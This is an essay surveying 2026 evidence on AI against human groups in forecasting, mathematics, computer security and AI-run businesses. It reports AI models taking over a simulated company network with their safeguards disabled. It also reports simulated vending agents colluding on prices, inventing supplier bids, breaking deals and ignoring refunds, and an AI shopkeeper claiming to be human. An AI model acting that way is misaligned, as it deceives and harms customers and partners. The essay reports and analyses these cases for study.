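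The argument needs the ceiling to be close to the level of the best people, but nobody has measured where it is. The gap in skill between people suggests that it isn't near the ordinary level. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study which found that superforecasters, the small group with the best records, can tell which events will happen 300 days ahead about as well as regular forecasters can 60 days ahead. This doesn't show whether superforecasters are near the ceiling themselves.

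### AI against expert forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus compares teams of AI forecasting bots with its professional forecasters. The most recent contest used 99 questions on events in the first months of 2026. The combined forecasts of ten professionals scored an average of 1.25 points a question higher than those of the top ten bots, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.37 to 4.87. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points.

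Nine of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot. The bots also improved more through better systems than through larger groups. The best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points. Small teams of bots trailed them by around 2, but teams of 30 or more did clearly worse because they included weaker bots.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing current AI systems with people who had stopped forecasting for the test two years earlier. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because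 it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Another difficulty with the "AI alone" side of this test is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. That price already reflects the opinions of many people. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price they saw. An AI can score well by staying close to the price, so its result partly reflects the traders' judgement.

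AI bots then took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the summer Metaculus Cup, which ended in September 2026. Astral Codex Ten reports that, earlier in the summer, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. One person in Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours, by his own estimate, for a couple of thousand dollars. The cup has only about 50 questions, so luck affects the rankings, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world.

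The cup also comes closer to testing Benthall's objection than it appears to, because many of the humans were using AI. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that top human forecasters use AI for research and analysis. People with AI tools therefore lost first place to AI. But nobody controlled which tools they had, and a person with a chatbot may have been competing against a much better specialised system.

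These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction. The two would expect rough equality if both sides were near the ceiling, but it would also appear just before AI pulled ahead. Astral Codex Ten expects it to be clear within two years which explanation is right. The results already show that people have lost the lead they had in 2025, and that the "simple automated tools" in the prediction have become systems that can compete without human help.

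An AI forecast can be more useful than an equally accurate human one because it is cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch and had it in five minutes. At that price, an organisation could get forecasts for decisions that it would never have taken to a human panel.

People may keep an advantage on less standard questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how a change in police budgets would affect crime. Forecasts many years ahead are largely untested for both people and AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI went on to solve one. Combining their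 forecasts would not have helped, because people and AI made the same mistake.

The evidence on persuasion tests the prediction less directly. In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people or Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to talk others into particular answers in a quiz with cash prizes. The AI succeeded more often than the people, whether the answer was right or wrong, and anyone it talked into a wrong answer lost money. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants with a bonus for success, not trained negotiators with AI tools, and the stakes were far smaller than someone's savings. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, nevertheless treats the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be.

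### Answering a question and choosing it

The organisers wrote the questions in all these forecasting trials, so the trials measure only whether people help to answer them. An organisation also has to decide which questions to ask.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of AI forecasts of a bakery's next-day sales, in which the most accurate forecast didn't necessarily lead to the best business result. The owner can improve the decision about how much to bake without improving the forecast. For example, if the AI correctly forecasts sales of 100 loaves, the owner may still want to bake 110, because regular customers who find empty shelves might not come back.

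However, the AI could also have worked out how many loaves to bake if it had known that the owner cared about keeping regular customers. Choosing useful questions is partly a skill, and AI is beginning to acquire it. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced systems can come up with their own questions about the future. A trial could test this skill by giving people, AI and mixed teams a goal, such as raising the bakery's profits over a year, and letting each decide what to find out.

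If the bakery's owner would rather make a smaller profit than dismiss an old employee, no test of accuracy can show that this is a mistake, because it is a choice about what the bakery is for. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. People could go on doing this even if they added nothing to the AI's results. But choosing a goal doesn't make an organisation better at reaching it, so an organisation whose people contributed only that choice would have no advantage over an equally capable AI with a different goal.

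## AI and research communities in mathematics and computer security

Mathematics and computer security come closest to allowing a direct comparison between AI and large groups of people. In 2026, AI systems took on problems that whole research communities had worked on for years, and success in both fields is fairly easy to check. A computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean. People then only have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove.

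### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to tell whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each.

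On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that such a breakdown can happen. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spins ever faster as it shrinks and stretches, while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found its result. On September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set agents running a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message other members of their group.

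OpenAI's researchers made several decisions that affected the result. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. They also set some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. When nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

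The group that found the proof had received ideas in this way and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents did all of this work, each sent an average of about 270 messages, or three an hour. Even if the average message was 1,000 tokens long, messages made up about 2% of what the agents wrote. The agents seem to have spent most of their effort working separately, though these figures leave out the effort of reading one another's messages.

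OpenAI reports no attempt by a single agent to solve the same problem, so nobody knows how much the other agents added. Toby Ord estimates that completion time falls with the square root of the number of agents. If so, 10,000 agents would be 100 times faster than one, and a single agent would have needed about a year. This is little more than a guess, because Ord's figures come from much smaller teams, but the large group may have only saved time on a problem that one agent could eventually have solved.

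### The work the agents built on

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' approach to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combine an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a flow that breaks down. By 2023, they had done this for the Euler equations, but the force they needed was not smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize. The agents kept the force smooth.

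Few mathematicians worked on this question full-time, and most used other methods. The 90 years without a solution are therefore not equivalent to 90 years of work by a large, coordinated team like the one Google DeepMind imagines in its definition of ASI. The agents could have worked up to a combined 880,000 hours in those 88 hours, as much as 44 people working 2,000 hours a year for a decade.

A much smaller team was also close. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for about a year with AI models from several companies. By August 22 they had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. Rumours of their progress prompted OpenAI to start, and it is easier to commit millions of dollars to a problem that somebody else seems to have solved. OpenAI says that neither its researchers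 nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes in November than OpenAI's. The two mathematicians worked closely with AI, while OpenAI used 10,000 agents with light supervision. This isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had two more months and used different models.

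### Hundreds of results from single agents

OpenAI's next release suggests that the model mattered more than the number of agents working together. On October 6 the company published 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced on 372 groups of related problems. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims about single agents as unverified until others could use the model and repeat the results.

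The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions to this procedure. One was a paper on the Riemann hypothesis, which people edited to make it more readable.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they solved roughly 9%. The company didn't say which ones they had failed to solve. If each failure used as much computing as the average success, the total including failures was about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per solved problem. That is still far less than the years people had spent on some of them.

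When OpenAI released its solutions, 127 of the solved problems had Lean proofs. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. It also reports that the release included solutions to 90 of the 500 problems on one list of the most important problems in mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of prime numbers with the points where a certain function, now called the zeta function, equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann hypothesized that this real part is always 1/2. If he was right, a simple formula for the number of primes below any given number is as accurate as it can possibly be.

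Before October, mathematicians could only rule out zeros in a region near 1 that became ever thinner as the imaginary part grew. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which rules out zeros in a strip of constant width. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the proof combined many ideas that people had already toyed with.

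On November 20, Alpöge published a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day, after using several independent checking programs. Keating's first impression was that the proof took a completely different approach from the October one. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested shortly before that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

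Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the matching situation for the real problem. Claude then produced dozens of steps that astonished him, and near the end it "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from one of OpenAI's October results to November 16, so the work took about six weeks. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing he used, which makes it hard to divide the credit.

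The six weeks also don't include Alpöge's preparation. He had wanted to solve the problem since childhood and had studied the mathematics he thought it would need.

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who worked without AI, may also have come close. On the same day, he released an incomplete proof of about 900 pages after almost 12 years of work. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral supervisor, considered it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it wasn't ready for publication. If the proof turns out to be right, the best human effort was not decades behind, though it took about 100 times as long.

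### Computer science and optimisation

AI also overturned some assumptions that theoretical computer scientists had relied on. The most important concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The best algorithms known before 2026 reduced the exponent to about 0.39*n*, but it still grew in proportion to *n*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no algorithm could avoid such growth.

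On October 26, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation with a Lean proof. Anthropic published its own and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both refutations showed that the exponent can grow more slowly than *n*. If, purely for illustration, it grew like the square root of *n*, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2³⁹⁰⁰, which is still too many for any existing computer. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, so they no longer show that those problems are hard. Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

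The hypothesis had lasted about 25 years, perhaps partly because so many computer scientists believed it. Few people will spend years looking for an algorithm they think can't exist. The same was once true of Navier–Stokes. Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed solutions could break down. An operator with cheap agents can assign some of them to each side of a question, as OpenAI did. This may be an advantage over research communities, and one that has little to do with intelligence.

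In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem means that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about random data can't, for most inputs, get by with reading exponentially less of the data than an ordinary computer would. Scott Aaronson, who had proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that the proof had a Lean certificate and that experts had gone through and understood it.

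On November 24, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a new algorithm for linear programming, which companies use to decide, for instance, how much of each product to make with limited labour and materials. The number of steps the algorithm needs doesn't depend on the number of digits in the figures, and it grows only moderately with the number of products and limits. The other result, which has been verified in Lean, disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the conjecture that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional solid. The simplex method, a standard technique for linear programming, moves along such edges, so it must sometimes take a very long route.

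### Open problems and chosen successes

Four of the Millennium problems remained open in late November: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and part of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI's agents tried all four in September without success, but the researchers moved agents away once Navier–Stokes looked more promising. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Aaronson wrote in November that he felt a proof was not far off, while Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime from people or machines.

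*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, reports that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how rich its supply of solutions in whole numbers and fractions is. People had raised the record only from 28 to 29 between 2006 and 2024. But the AI-assisted searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody has settled whether ranks can grow without limit.

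Companies choose which successes to publish, so lists of solved problems make AI look more reliable than it is. In August, OpenAI published ten results by an early version of Astra. Willison (2026) noted that the company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Tests with problems fixed in advance avoid this bias. In June, Howlett (2026) reported that the best model on one such test got six or seven of ten research-level questions basically right. The strongest models are now much better, but that score made AI look less reliable than a list of that month's successes would have.

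The Millennium problems are also a useful test because the Clay Institute chose them long before modern AI existed. People had solved one of the seven in 26 years, and AI systems, with varying amounts of human help, solved two of the remaining six in under three months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, as thezvi reports, made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that earlier results left open whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

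### Breaking into a simulated company

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of its hardest simulated company network. They did so without human help in every completed run. The network was well protected, with no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, about what a consultant might charge for an hour or two. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this network. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

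The test made things easier for the models in three ways. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such requests, the network had no active defenders, and an error in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of defenders matters most for a comparison with organisations, because a company's security staff can notice an intruder, cut off access and change the network during an attack. The result shows that the models can defeat protections a company has already put in place, but not that they can do so while its staff are responding.

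### Flaws that people had missed

AI has also found many flaws in widely used software. *From AGI to ASI* mentions that OpenAI's AI found nearly 1,000 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The AI also confirmed the flaws and drafted fixes. Thousands of programmers have worked on the kernel since 1991, and anyone can read its code, so one of the world's largest groups of reviewers had missed these flaws.

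In other cases, people worked with the AI. In October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found during audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had within weeks found two weaknesses in an outdated form of RSA encryption.

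Defenders can use the same abilities. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Such work used to be so slow that verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. The new proofs cover more limited properties, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the proofs suggest that organisations can use AI to make their software much harder to attack, if they install the repairs before attackers find the flaws.

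### Organisations on both sides

Companies with large budgets ran nearly all of these systems. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the company spent several million dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes alone. It had already paid to develop the model. Under Benthall's definition, the agents were part of OpenAI's information technology, so the mathematical results compare organisations that have the newest AI with research communities that worked without it.

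The results show that people's share of the work can become very small. Alpöge guided Claude towards the right ideas for weeks, while OpenAI's researchers mostly allocated agents and passed on insights. For most of the October results, they wrote a single prompt. An organisation that contributes only a prompt and a budget to each proof has gained enormous power in mathematics, but the AI does nearly all of the mathematical thinking.

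People also contributed indirectly, through earlier work. Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean use Mathlib, a library of basic mathematics that volunteers had built over years. OpenAI's agents could read the published literature, including Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Because this work is public, an AI working alone could use it too, but it would not have the same head start in a field where the most useful knowledge was secret.

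Research communities also do more than solve problems. After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields Medallists warned in an open letter that using open problems to test new models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians signed it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found an October paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nobody yet fully understands that proof. AI is not yet doing the whole job of a mathematical community, but an AI could use a result without people understanding it.

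### From proofs to politics

Mathematics suits AI collectives unusually well because failed attempts do little harm when answers are easy to check. A proof checker can also mark a model's practice answers automatically during training. Computer security is similar, because an attacker usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

A company deciding whether to buy a competitor has no such checker. It can make the purchase only once, and it will never know what would have happened otherwise. In politics, the people affected by a plan also respond to it, and they may respond differently if it is tried again.

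Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. Understanding AI considers the less alarming possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible if tasks like planning a wedding are hard to test. They differ more over how much of the world is like mathematics, which the results of 2026 can't settle.

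Organisations can partly test much of what they do. A logistics company can measure whether its parcels arrive on time, and an investment fund can check the value of its shares every day. Managing people is harder to measure, because a manager who raises output this quarter may drive away the best staff by the next.

An AI that was superhuman only in testable fields could still seriously threaten organisations, because they depend on computers it might break into. It could steal money, copy secret plans or shut down a factory without being good at politics. Using that access to gain lasting control would be harder. For example, an AI that had broken into a defence ministry's computers could misjudge how the government would react to discovering the breach.

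## Businesses that use AI and businesses run by AI

A company has to use sales, profits and output per worker, often over several years, to judge whether it hired the right manager or opened a shop in the right street, because no proof checker can verify such decisions. Companies have used computers since the 1950s, so there is a long record of what they gain by owning them.

### The productivity paradox

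In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, roughly half the rate of the previous 25 years. Growth then rose to about 3% a year for a decade before slowing again. Economists call this long delay the productivity paradox.

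The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that the gains from electricity had taken even longer to arrive. The first factories to use it swapped their steam engines for large electric motors but kept the old shafts and belts, so the machines had to stay where they were. The big gains came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations opened. By then, factories were giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines in the order of the work.

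Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found a similar delay in 527 large American companies between 1987 and 1994. Computers added about as much to output as their cost would suggest over a single year, but up to five times as much over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to the new procedures and skills that companies slowly build around their computers.

One of their examples was a manufacturer of medical products, which they called MacroMed. It bought computer-controlled machines that could switch quickly between products, but the workers went on making long runs of the same product. They had learned on the old equipment that stopping a machine wasted time. The company eventually installed the new machines at a separate site with young employees who did not have the old habits. Output rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors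 from looking in.

The gains from computers depend on management as well as time. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen reported in 2012 that British workplaces owned by American multinationals got more out of their computers than those owned by other foreign multinationals. Workplaces in Britain that American companies took over showed the same advantage afterwards. The researchers attributed much of the advantage to stricter American practices for promoting, rewarding and dismissing staff, which competitors could not acquire just by buying the same computers.

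### Who makes the decisions

Computers also change who decides things inside a company. In a simple model of a firm, workers deal with routine problems and pass unusual ones up to a manager. Workers can solve more problems themselves if it becomes easier to look things up, but they pass more up if it becomes easier to ask the manager.

Bloom, Luis Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen tested this in 2014 on American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more freedom where they could use enterprise software, which combines data on orders, stock and costs. Production workers had more freedom where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Managers also supervised more people where either type of software was in use. But where companies had better internal networks, both workers and plant managers had less freedom, because head office could more easily decide for them.

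AI could push in either direction. A model that answers a technician's questions works like the enterprise software, while a model that reads every technician's reports for the chief executive works like the network. Adopting AI therefore won't necessarily make a company act more like a single agent with a single goal.

This history suggests that Benthall was partly right that AI's advantages carry over to organisations. Computers made many companies more productive, but usually only after years of reorganisation, which often cost more than the machines. The pharmacy chain CVS had to change the order of its work before its software could help. Like MacroMed's new site, a business that used AI for everything from its first day would have no old habits to overcome, but it would still have to find out which procedures work.

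### AI and company output in 2025 and 2026

Early results for AI look much like those for computers. In 2025, Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied tens of thousands of manufacturers using US Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021. At first, companies that adopted AI became about 1.3 percentage points less productive, and the estimated loss was much larger after the researchers adjusted for differences between adopters and other companies. Early adopters tended to grow faster later. Most of this AI was industrial software that predated current language models.

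In 2026, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimated from data on more than 12,000 European companies that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% on average without reducing employment in the short term. Medium-sized and large companies got most of the benefit, and those that also invested in training and software gained more.

A survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues had less favourable results. Imas and colleagues cite it as evidence that economic effects have been small. It covered almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

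The last two results are hard to reconcile. If four-fifths of companies gained nothing, the remaining fifth would have to gain 20% on average to bring the overall average to 4%. The samples and methods differ, though, and executives may not notice a 4% change when sales rise and fall by more than that for other reasons.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records up to 2024. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average. The researchers found no significant effect on pay or working hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 2%.

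All these figures predate the agents of late 2026, so they can't show what those agents do for companies. Imas and colleagues write that by October 2026 AI had had no large effects on employment, but start-ups were leaner, hierarchies were flatter, and demand for experienced managers was steady or rising.

### How savings disappear inside a company

Trials with individual workers have sometimes found much larger gains than 3% or 4%. This is partly because a trial usually covers one task, and employees do many. Suppose the staff of an insurance company spend 20% of their time writing letters, and AI halves the time each letter takes. This saves 10% of their time. If only half of the staff use the AI, the average saving is 5%. If checking the AI's letters uses up two-fifths of the time saved, the average saving falls to 3%.

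In an eight-hour day, 3% is about 14 minutes. That isn't enough for the company to do without any one employee, and staff may spend the time on other emails or a longer break. Even if they use it to prepare more claims, customers won't get their money sooner while every claim waits for the same two people to approve it. To turn the time saved into output, the company has to redesign the work, for example by letting AI settle small claims without approval.

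Dividing work among several agents can create new problems. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, simulated 8,000 office tasks under seven ways of organising agents. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse than simpler ones, because handoffs between agents lost information and somebody then had to check the result. Liu counts a slightly better answer that is hard to check as a worse result for the organisation. This makes sense for a law firm, whose lawyers remain responsible for the advice whoever drafted it. The evidence comes from simulations and test runs, so it doesn't show how large these problems are in real companies.

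Customers also receive some of the gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. If every insurer adopts the same AI and competition forces prices down, revenue per worker may not rise at any of them. Company accounts can therefore understate how much more an industry can do.

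### An AI shopkeeper

If the benefits are delayed because people have to be reorganised, AI might do better when it runs the whole business. Anthropic first tried this in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claudius, a modified version of Claude, ran a small shop for the staff. Anthropic had told Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

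In the first phase, in the first half of 2025, Claudius lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines running on six different models. They had made more than $14,000 in sales, but according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in to help.

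The office shop was profitable by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits newer models and better tools. Anthropic also found that Claudius did much better when it had to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. An AI chief executive helped much less, because it approved most of the generous offers it was supposed to prevent. Like the companies of the 1990s, the shop needed better routines as well as better technology.

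Claudius remained easy to mislead. It was ready to agree a price in advance for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that American law bans such contracts. When Andon Labs put a similar machine in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock.

### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending machine business. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Its score is its average final balance over five runs.

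Every model failed when the first version appeared in late 2024. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote to the FBI about a supposed financial crime and declared its business metaphysically impossible. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human score, though that score came from one person's single attempt.

In a contest that Andon Labs reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines and could email one another. Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented bids from rival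 suppliers, broke agreements with the other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Anthropic had used findings about earlier models to reduce deception in Claude Opus 4.8, but the improvement did not last into Opus 5. The profits may not carry over to real businesses, because a real supplier might stop selling to a customer that invents bids, and a real customer who never gets a refund can go to court.

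### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since put AI in charge of two businesses that anyone can walk into. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the first, a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. An agent called Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to run the shop at a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

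By September 2026, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon, and the store sold an odd collection of games, books and soap dispensers. To buy a drink, he had to order from Luna by telephone while a human clerk stood at the counter.

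Luna was also slow to deal with an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and for months responded with warnings and extra training. Andon Labs finally told Luna to look up its rules and judge whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. One of the company's founders thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

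An AI called Mona manages the Stockholm café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

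These mistakes may not reflect what the strongest models could do, since Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's most capable model by then. But most of the mistakes have little to do with difficult reasoning. Both managers lacked the everyday knowledge that a person gets from being in the place they run. Luna, for instance, repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to pick it up.

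### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering Pion, its platform for AI-run companies, to others. A person sets the strategy, and a lead agent divides the work among other models that can use email, a telephone, a browser and bank accounts. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес*, noted that Andon Labs' own projects on Pion were still losing money.

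A test with newer models and no human help had the same result. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses on November 30, with $1,000 for each business. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and products that customers could get just by asking a chatbot. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reported that all 15 had lost money when the test ended. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 a business. It sold nothing, but it had spent only $65 on advertising for each one.

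The best result came from doing very little, so the ranking measures caution more than business skill. Most businesses started by people would also lose money in their first three days, because they pay for advertising before customers arrive. The test had no human entrants for comparison.

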